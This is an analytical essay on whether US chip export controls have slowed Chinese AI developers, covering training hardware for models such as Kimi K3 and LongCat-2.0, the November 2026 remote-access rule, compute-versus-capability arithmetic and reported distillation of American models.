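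Meituan's technical description is more cautious. As xyzlabs points out, it refers to "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of closely connected chips built for one kind of work. The term doesn't identify a manufacturer or a country. However, The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* includes a statement in which Meituan refers to "domestic computing clusters", so the vague wording is not a retraction.

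The size of the cluster makes the claim easier to believe. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. At V3's rate, this would take 6.3 million H800-hours, or 12.6 million if each token required twice as much computation. Even if each Chinese chip did only a quarter of an H800's useful work, 50,000 of them would finish the larger amount in six weeks. Keeping that many chips working together is probably harder than getting enough total computing power. Meituan reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but outsiders can't check this from the published weights.

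Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 was "trained entirely on Chinese chips" may also cover less than it appears to. Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, it concerns the full training run and doesn't necessarily include earlier experiments. Meituan did have access to Nvidia hardware. China Economic Review's *Meituan enters open-source AI race* reports that the company measured the speed of its previous model, LongCat-Flash, on H800s, though this isn't evidence that it used them for LongCat-2.0.

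The chips Meituan used may contain foreign parts, as Huawei's leading chip of 2025 did. If their memory came from stockpiles that Chinese companies built up before the December 2024 controls, the model is partly another example of the delay between buying hardware and releasing models. It would be much stronger evidence that China can do without imports if Chinese factories made both the processors and the memory. Meituan would have to identify the chips and their production dates to settle this.

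In either case, LongCat-2.0 would show that Chinese-designed chips can train a large model, but not whether China can make enough of them for every developer. Fifty thousand chips are only about 3% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### How reliable are the accounts?

Companies have different reasons to misreport their chips. A developer that admitted to buying H100s or Blackwells would risk American penalties and might displease Beijing, which has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. Meituan has an incentive to say it trained a model on Chinese chips, because the claim brings good publicity and Beijing wants to hear that those chips work.

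The accusers also have an interest in how K3 is explained. If Moonshot needed smuggled chips, the White House can blame K3 on weak enforcement rather than on misconceived controls. Alibaba supplies computing power in China and abroad, so it has reason to be careful about what it confirms.

The best evidence therefore comes from facts that are hard for a company to fake, such as DeepSeek's engineering for slow links. Tencent's code is weaker evidence because it would also run on chips that Tencent had a reason to hide. No comparable technical evidence has emerged for Meituan or for the original training of V4.

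Chinese developers have also become less open about their chips. In 2024, DeepSeek disclosed the type and number of chips used to train V3 and how many hours they ran. Moonshot disclosed only the chip type for K2 in 2025, and nothing about K3's chips in 2026. Moonshot may have withheld this because it has something to hide, but American developers also keep their training hardware secret for commercial reasons.

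| Model and release | Training chips | How and when obtained | Legal under US rules? | Quality of evidence | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | 2,048 H800s for V3; disputed for R1's further training | Probably bought between October 2022 and October 2023 | Yes, for H800s | Good for V3, weaker for R1 | Delayed effect, made possible by a badly set threshold |
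| Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | H20s, number unknown | Probably bought after October 2023 | Yes | Fairly good | Failure, because a usable chip stayed legal |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poor | None |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Meituan | Unknown | Depends on the parts inside | Company claim only | Failure through domestic substitution, or delayed effect if the memory was stockpiled |
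| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 20,000 Nvidia chips, possibly H200s; possibly GB300s | At least partly rented, dates unknown | Renting abroad yes, buying Blackwells no | Conflicting | Failure through a third country or smuggling, unless the chips were old |

The right-hand column shows why it is hard to judge the controls as a whole. DeepSeek benefited from a gap in the 2022 rule, Tencent from a chip that the 2023 rule allowed, and Moonshot probably from the freedom to rent chips abroad. Washington has since restricted all three routes, so a model that benefited from one of them is weak evidence about how well the present rules will work.

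The sample is also biased, because people investigate the chips behind models that have succeeded. Suppose ten Chinese companies tried to build a frontier model and the controls kept seven from getting enough chips. If the other three got around the shortage and released strong models, anyone who studied only those three would conclude that the controls never stop anyone. Even a successful developer may have had to settle for a smaller or later model than it wanted. Moonshot's 20,000 chips, for instance, don't show how many it would have used if it could have bought them freely.

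## What evidence is there that the controls have slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of chips since at least 2024, and several have turned users away because they lacked compute. Controls on chipmaking equipment have also very probably kept China's own chip production small. Evidence that the controls have delayed particular models is newer and weaker. Most of it dates from November 2026, when Tencent said its next model would take longer and unnamed insiders said much the same about Moonshot and Z.ai.

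### Complaints about chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The historian Chris Miller quotes this in AI Frontiers and says Liang has repeatedly called access to chips his greatest challenge.

Liang may benefit from complaining about a chip shortage, because it makes his models look more impressive and may get him help from Beijing. But if he wanted Washington to lift the controls, he would do better to call them useless. He also made the complaint before R1 made DeepSeek famous, when few people in Washington were listening to him.

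Liang was more specific in July 2026, in a meeting he thought was private. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that he spent about four hours answering investors' questions during DeepSeek's first institutional funding round, and that a transcript then spread online. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

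Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that ratio reasonable for running models. But they estimate that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as one Huawei chip when training large models, so the 16,000 would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. That is about 4,000 to 5,000 H100e, roughly twice the capacity of the cluster that trained V3 in 2024.

Liang didn't mean his remarks to be published, so they deserve more trust than an interview, but he was asking for money and had a reason to make his chip supply sound adequate. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, so it shows how little Huawei had added rather than DeepSeek's total compute.

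How developers use their Nvidia chips is probably better evidence than anything they say. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve these chips for their most important training runs. They estimate that a run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, but could theoretically take about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. A developer that could do equally well with Chinese chips would have little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand, let alone buy them from smugglers.

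Executives at the big cloud companies have their own products to sell. Wang Qi of Tencent Cloud suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making models scarcer or more expensive to run. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was much more optimistic in November 2026, when he told analysts that the company's own chips could already train very large models (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He also said that domestic compute is developing faster than Alibaba expected (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*). Alibaba plans to list T-Head, the subsidiary that designs its chips, on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu's claims are partly advertising.

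### Limits on users

Turning customers away costs a company money, so it is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint about one. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid API after releasing R1. Moonshot closed new subscriptions three days after launching K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were approaching its capacity limit. Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added compute.

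Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes the closure to both surging demand and a shortage of compute. Any company can misjudge demand in the first days of a launch, but one that can buy all the chips it wants can usually rent a few thousand more within days. A closure of two or three days would therefore be weak evidence that the controls have slowed Moonshot, and one of several weeks would be much stronger evidence.

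In November 2026 DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off free users' long conversations and limiting their daily use and the amount of text they could enter. Lim (2026) says in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that the purpose was to save scarce compute. This is weaker evidence than Moonshot's closure, because free users bring in no revenue and any company short of money or chips would restrict them first.

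Miller cites media reports from around 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies managed badly. If these reports are right, China is short of good chips in well-run clusters, and the controls explain only part of that shortage. Miller wonders whether the controls also made the waste worse by convincing officials that every state company needed AI chips, but he calls the evidence for this weak.

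Chip prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on companies' public statements. According to EconoTimes's summary of a researcher's comments, controlled chips had become more expensive in China, which is consistent with a shrinking supply. But growing demand would also raise prices, and buyers outside China were also waiting months for Nvidia's newest chips. The difference between prices in China and elsewhere would be better evidence, since worldwide demand affects both.

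None of this shows that Chinese models are worse than they would have been without the controls. Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, although they may have made it harder to serve users. His main evidence was that Chinese and American models had similar benchmark scores. But similar scores don't show that the controls had little effect on quality, because Chinese models might have improved faster with more chips.

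### What SMIC could have produced

Miller makes a stronger case about chip production. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to SMIC, which could otherwise have bought them from 2019. If SMIC had done so, Beijing would probably have increased its subsidies to help the company enter the market for advanced chips. Miller thinks SMIC would then have made far more advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC.

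Western chipmakers would probably also have invested less, because they would have expected SMIC to drive down profits, as Chinese companies have done in older kinds of chips. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, would have had better tools for producing high-bandwidth memory, which is now the main limit on Huawei's output.

If EUV machines at SMIC had let Chinese companies produce even a tenth of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, they would have added 2.3 million H100e that year. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025.

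The EUV ban, unlike the chip rules of the last two years, has had long enough to affect current models. Equipping a factory and then training a model takes years, but without the ban, Chinese models trained on chips made with EUV machines would still have started to appear between about 2022 and 2026.

Miller's counterfactual is still a guess. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines but haven't come close to TSMC in AI chips, so SMIC might also have struggled to use them well. But the gap between those two companies and TSMC also makes Miller's prediction easier to satisfy than it sounds, because SMIC could have passed them both and still made far fewer AI chips than TSMC.

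The result also depends on which other restrictions one assumes were absent. The October 2022 rules covered many other chipmaking tools, and SMIC would have gained less from EUV machines if it still lacked those tools. The EUV ban also came before the controls on AI chips, so even if Miller is right, his argument doesn't show that banning Nvidia's sales worked.

Miller cited the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 800,000. But Huawei got many of the processors in those chips from TSMC, through a shell company that had obtained more than 2 million by 2024, so the higher figure doesn't mean that SMIC was four times as productive as Miller thought.

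The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, agrees in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that the EUV ban has worked. It says that Huawei's low output leaves Chinese developers without enough compute to serve users around the world. It also describes a gap in the 2022 controls. SMIC and Huawei are still acquiring older machines that use deep ultraviolet light and adapting them for work their makers did not intend.

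### The reaction to the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the closest thing to a test of the controls. It came suddenly, threatened compute that companies were already using, and affected companies that rent chips abroad much more than companies that own them. Tencent and Alibaba were due to report their results that week, so their executives had to answer questions about it within days.

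Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the rule "unfortunate" and said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported him as saying that both rented and self-built compute were constrained, but that Tencent was becoming more efficient every year. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, because it mostly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

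Tencent has published enough for its delay to be measured. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese newsletter's analysis of Tencent's results, lists a Hunyuan release about every two months: a preview of Hy3 in late April, the finished Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the finished Hy4 on 4 November. According to the newsletter, investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year.

Tencent is also getting out of some contracts for compute that it had paid for in advance, which Mitchell attributed to the recent changes. This is the most concrete effect reported so far. Tencent made about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) in prepayments in the third quarter, mainly for compute. Without them, its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan instead of minus 69.1 billion. Mitchell said some of the money could return in later quarters, but he did not say how much. Refunds would appear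 in Tencent's accounts, where an exaggeration would be harder to hide than in a remark to analysts.

However, Tencent doesn't appear to be short of every kind of compute. In its results announcement, Tencent said it had given more compute to customers who rent chips or run models on its systems, and its income from renting out GPUs rose by more than 30% in a quarter. Those figures predate the rule, and some of the rented chips may be good at running models but poor at training them.

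Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter. Wu said that the rule would affect next year's products and services and that growth might slow to between 30% and 45%, before returning to at least 50% in 2028. After one year, that would leave revenue 5% to 15% lower than if growth had stayed at 53%. Caixin reports that Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and expects to get most of its new AI compute from T-Head after 2027.

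T-Head's next chips won't enter mass production until 2027 and 2028, so the news site ifeng expects Alibaba's supply to be tight for a period before then. It quotes the Japanese bank Mizuho, which thinks the rule will delay growth but that scarcity may help Alibaba keep its prices up. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models, so his forecast is evidence about compute sales but not yet about model capability.

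KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises accounts from Reuters and The Information, whose sources were unnamed insiders. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's development of K3. If Moonshot loses all access to compute abroad, the time between its top models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until about mid-2027.

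Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but by late November it was aiming for the end of the year. The new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Outside experts also expect delays. According to EconoTimes, Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint thinks that specialised AI companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot will suffer most, and that DeepSeek may do better because it has designed its models for efficiency and already uses some Huawei chips. Sun also pointed to data-centre projects in Southeast Asia that now have trouble showing investors where their customers will come from. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing another reason to develop its own. Lau made the same prediction about Chinese chips.

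### Other explanations for the delays

So far these are almost all expectations, since nobody could have observed a year-long delay within two weeks. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of that compute was probably still running when the reports appeared. Some had already gone, since Tencent was leaving contracts and Moonshot had reportedly scrapped its deal in Indonesia.

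The prediction for Moonshot also assumes that the company loses all of its foreign compute. That may not happen, because BIS can grant licences and the rule still allows smaller rentals. If Moonshot loses only half, its delay should be shorter.

Even the six-month baseline is questionable. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so a K4 in mid-2027 would keep the same one-year interval between whole-numbered versions. The interval is six months only if one counts intermediate models such as K2 Thinking. If Moonshot releases another strong intermediate model in early 2027, K4's later arrival will be very weak evidence of a slowdown.

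K4 might have taken longer even without the controls. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, July 2026) reported that Moonshot wanted the model to be significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more Blackwell chips to train it. As an illustration, if K3's main training run took a month on 20,000 H200s and K4 needs five times as much computation, K4's run would take five months on the same cluster. The controls may be why Moonshot can't simply get a larger cluster, but its decision to build a larger model also adds to the wait.

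It is unclear how much of GLM-5.5's delay comes from the rule. KIberblick describes the move from November to the end of the year separately from any further delay the restrictions might cause, whereas EconoTimes mentions reports attributing Z.ai's delay in general to the latest restrictions. Releases often slip by a few weeks anyway, so a slip well into 2027 would be better evidence that the rule had an effect.

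American companies were also making it harder for competitors to train on their models' outputs. KIberblick attributes the slowdown at Moonshot and Z.ai to these safeguards against distillation and to the chip rules. If both companies release late, the delay alone won't show which measure caused it.

Companies also have a reason to blame Washington when they have disappointing news to explain, and Tencent's quarterly revenue was 207.3 billion yuan, below the 210.2 billion that analysts had expected. But Lau was answering an analyst's question about the rule, and he could have said that it was too early to tell, as Wu did about Qwen. Instead he admitted that the next model would be late, which was unlikely to please shareholders.

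The motives of the unnamed insiders are harder to judge. Moonshot had been raising money at ever higher valuations over the summer. A warning that its next model could take a year would not help it with investors, but might help with the Chinese officials who allocate domestic chips or the American officials who decide on export licences.

### What data from 2027 would confirm an effect

The table compares each company's earlier pace or plan with what people expected after the rule.

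| Company | Next major model at the earlier pace or plan | Expected after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | About January 2027 | About mid-2027, if all overseas access ends |
| Z.ai | November 2026 | End of 2026, or early 2027 or later |
| Tencent | Hy5 preview around the end of 2026, finished version around March 2027 | Later, with no date given |
| Alibaba | No date given | "Too early" to say |

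Models that arrive on time in early 2027 would be weak evidence that the rule has no effect, because their developers could have finished the main training run before the February deadline. Some will probably hurry to do so. At the usual pace, a training run that starts just after the deadline leads to a release between mid-July and mid-December, so the second half of 2027 is the fairest period for judging the rule.

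Release dates are also not enough, since a company can meet its schedule with a smaller or weaker model. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would help. K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, and the American frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. To match that pace, the best Chinese model would have to reach about 171 by July 2027 and 178 by the end of 2027. A six-month delay would leave it about seven points short. K3's score was uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction, so a six-month delay should be visible, but a delay of a month or two would not be.

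Differences between Chinese companies would be more informative than the average. If the rule matters, developers that relied on rented foreign chips should fall behind those that own their chips or can use Chinese ones. Moonshot, for instance, should slow down more than DeepSeek. If DeepSeek and Alibaba slow down just as much, safeguards against distillation or a shared technical difficulty would become a more likely cause. Alibaba's next Qwen model will be a particularly useful test because the company will train it on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes. If the model is strong and arrives on time, that would suggest a large company can replace the compute it loses abroad.

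Two kinds of records could show whether the companies lost compute. Tencent's accounts should show how much of its prepaid money it gets back, and BIS knows how many licences it grants to data centres with Chinese customers. If BIS approves most applications and Moonshot is still six months late, the rule is probably not the reason. Suppose instead that BIS refuses most of them and the rented clusters go to other customers. If several companies that relied on those clusters then release late or weaker models while the others keep their pace, the pattern would be hard to explain without the rule.

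## Why are the models so close when the computing power is so unequal?

The United States has about six times as much compute as Chinese developers can use, yet Kimi K3 came out less than five months after a similarly capable American model. Days before the release, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, later credited a small and very talented team with making up for much of the compute shortage.

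The argument that the controls failed rests on more than K3. China's share of the world's compute has been falling, but the capability gap, measured in months, has not clearly grown since early 2025. If good ideas can replace chips, stricter enforcement would not help either.

The lag between buying chips and releasing models partly explains why the models are so close. But even without any lag, a sixfold difference in compute would not put Chinese models years behind.

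### How many months is a shortage of compute worth?

Models improve because developers use more compute and find better methods. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that better methods make the same amount of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these make the largest training runs 12 to 15 times as effective every year.

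Suppose a Chinese developer knows the same methods as its American rivals but always has a sixth of their compute. At a growth rate of 13.5 times a year, it reaches any given American level t years late, where 13.5^t = 6. This gives t = ln 6 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.69 years, or about eight months.

By the same formula, K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months corresponds to roughly a third of the compute, which leaves a factor of about two to explain instead of six. The calculation is rough because capability depends on more than the size of a training run. If training compute now grows only threefold a year, a sixfold shortage corresponds to a lag of ten months. Either way, the gap is much smaller than the difference in compute seems to suggest.

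### Efficient models

K3 is a sparse model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 subnetworks, called experts, and only 16 of them run for each token. Including the parts that always run, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or 3.7%. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 27 times as much computation. The real reduction in computation is smaller, because a dense model could perform as well with fewer parameters.

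While developing K2, Moonshot found that adding experts kept reducing the model's errors even when the amount of computation stayed the same (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025).

K3 also saves computation on attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice as much text takes four times as much computation (*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*). Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and selectively discards information as it goes. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, this cuts memory use by up to 75% and can be up to six times as fast.

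Moonshot states in its technical report that these changes, together with better training methods and data, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. K3's design should therefore need about 40% of the computation that K2's would to reach the same result.

Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between K2 and K3, released a year apart, is large but not unusual. Lin and Heim, in The Wire China, say the compute needed for a given result has halved roughly every eight months over 12 years, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Moonshot's figure may leave out some improvements to the later stages of training, so its total progress could be faster. But if American developers improved their methods at the usual rate, the 2.5-fold gain would have helped Moonshot keep up without narrowing the gap.

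K3 also used more compute than K2. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3's main training run took 3.25 times as much compute as K2's if Moonshot used the same number of tokens, and 6.3 times as much if it used 30 trillion. In both cases, the extra compute contributed more to K3 than the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. K3 also uses more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the American frontier by several months more than K3 did. K3 is therefore a poor example of a model that succeeded without much compute.

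Sparse models save computation but not memory, because the chips must hold every expert in case the model needs it. At four bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. On its release page, Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked chips. High-bandwidth memory and fast links are among the hardest components for Chinese companies to get, so a sparse design can ease the shortage of computing power but worsen the shortage of memory or links.

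K3 isn't especially cheap to use either. Artificial Analysis found it costs an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, called it "very token hungry", meaning it generates a lot of text to complete a task. Somaia's version of the argument is consistent with this, since she says only that a small laboratory can train a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one".

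### The advantage of following

Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first. In Lin and Heim's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If methods and chips together improve by a factor of 4.05 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that matches a model five months later should pay about 44% less for the training run.

A follower should need fewer experiments than the leading company, because once it knows which approach succeeded, it can skip some of the ideas that didn't work. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering brought large gains, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Chinese companies also use each other's work. Moonshot's K2, for example, uses a memory-saving form of attention from DeepSeek's models.

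American developers can make their advances harder to replicate by publishing less, but a released model still shows rivals what is possible. Chip controls can't prevent rivals from learning this, only limit how quickly they act on it.

This advantage helps a company catch up but is much less help in taking the lead, because a leader has nobody to copy. It would also exist without the controls. A Chinese company that invested later could stay a few months behind for years by repeating each American advance at a lower cost, as the later-investment explanation predicts. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers could have produced the same models first.

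### What distillation can replace

Distillation is most useful after the main training run, when a developer needs worked examples of solving problems, writing software and using tools. A stronger model can write these examples, invent exercises and grade the new model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, using their own models or models whose owners allow it. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

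Chinese companies that distil American models train on those models' answers, which saves the compute they would otherwise spend generating such data themselves. Heim and Huang had expected a shortage of this data to be one of the main effects of the controls. Distillation gets around that shortage because the answers are generated on American chips.

Training on examples of advanced reasoning doesn't replace the main training run or the chips needed to serve users. A developer must already have a capable model to benefit much from the examples, and training on them also takes compute, although far less than the main run.

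The best public figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Z.ai and 0.4 million to Xiaomi. Together, these make up the total of nearly 200 million reported in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

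The individual counts are hard to compare because DeepSeek's covers only 14 days, while Moonshot's covers May to July. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of useful text, all 190 million would produce 380 billion tokens, equal to 2.5% of the data in K2's main training run. Moonshot's 23 million would produce 46 billion, or 0.3%. The effect on a model can be much larger than the share of data, because a model learns more from a good worked solution than from a random web page. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillation could therefore improve a Chinese model a great deal, but it could not supply most of the training data.

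On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a stronger claim, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. MeriTalk reported that the campaigns involved billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The main training run of a single model uses trillions of tokens, so distillation can be the core of the strategy only if the quality of the distilled data matters far more than its quantity.

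China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*). The Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusation about K3 in July and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) wrote *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*, a few days before the company published K3's weights.

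The timing casts doubt on the White House accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and withdrew it for a time after the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny access to foreigners. Fable could therefore have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. In its September report, Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns targeted its older Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the safeguards. Moonshot may still have used a lot of material from Opus.

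Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert quoted by Just Security, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His claim is the best supported of these, but nobody has shown how much of the progress distillation explains.

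### The compute behind one model

The sixfold ratio compares countries, but no American laboratory trains a model on the whole country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, cloud customers and smaller AI companies used much of the rest.

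OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Both have far more than Moonshot's reported cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, but most of their compute doesn't go into training the next model. If OpenAI used 70% of its compute to run models for customers, about 510,000 H100e would remain for research and training. If a fifth of that went into its largest training run, the run would use about 100,000 H100e. Both shares are assumptions, and Moonshot's cluster is disputed, but the calculation shows how a company with 85 times as much compute as Moonshot might put only about five times as much into its best model.

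OpenAI can use the remaining 400,000 H100e to try far more ideas than Moonshot and to train several models at once. This advantage may appear only in later models, after successful experiments have led to better methods. Moonshot can then learn some of those methods using much less computing power.

The leading laboratories are also getting a larger share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If this happened, the best American models would have a larger advantage even if the ratio of compute between the two countries stayed the same.

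### Did the controls backfire?

Some critics say the controls made Chinese developers stronger. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) summed up an early version of this argument as "Scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully, whereas DeepSeek had to find more efficient ways to train its models. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has likewise said that her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute".

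Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, extend the argument from models to the whole industry. They say that three years of restrictions did not open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build cheaper, self-sufficient products and give them away. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

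The OpenRouter figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers who choose between models, many of whom care about price. They don't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and they don't show what Chinese companies would have achieved with more chips.

The investor Lawrence Lundy is more certain than either source, concluding from K3 in *The Once and Future Kimi* (2026) that the controls are definitely speeding up the improvements that erode America's advantage in compute. But a shortage can change what engineers work on without speeding up progress overall. Chinese laboratories have clearly concentrated on efficiency. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that they had reduced the complexity of attention calculations about tenfold. However, the best available measure of K3's overall gain is close to the long-term average, which developers achieved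 for most of those 12 years without chip restrictions.

Lin and Heim also object that American laboratories can adopt efficient methods from China and apply them to many more chips. If both sides become 2.5 times as efficient, a developer with six times the compute keeps its sixfold advantage. Moonshot has made its methods easy to adopt by publishing K3's weights and a technical report. Lundy places Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, in the same family of designs as K3. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time.

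This objection is weaker if American companies already had similar methods, because they would gain nothing from the Chinese ones. But in that case the controls wouldn't have given China an advantage in methods either. The controls would backfire only if the chip shortage led Chinese developers to find better methods that helped them more than their American rivals. That could happen for a few months before others copy a method, or if a method works particularly well on weaker chips.

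Lin and Heim's other objection is that a shortage of compute also prevents experiments. They note that if having less compute led to better innovation, small startups would lead the field rather than companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. DeepSeek V4 is an example of how a shortage can hold a developer back. According to Lawfare, its release was significantly delayed because DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips before going back to Nvidia's. Lawfare also cites a Chinese technology blogger who said that V4 handles only text because of "constraints on computing power and cash".

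Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice with K2, giving it 64 attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, where DeepSeek-V3 has 128. Doubling the number would have reduced errors by 0.5–1.2% but required 83% more computation to process long texts. Some of what people call efficiency is this kind of decision to accept slightly lower quality. It was probably a sensible choice for any company, but one with more chips could more easily have chosen the better model.

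The claim that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking is more convincing, since they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China wanted its own chips before 2022. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei had produced its first Ascend 910 before the October 2022 rule. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves report that Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese alternatives, to create demand for domestic chips. A government willing to do that might well have supported Huawei without any controls, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

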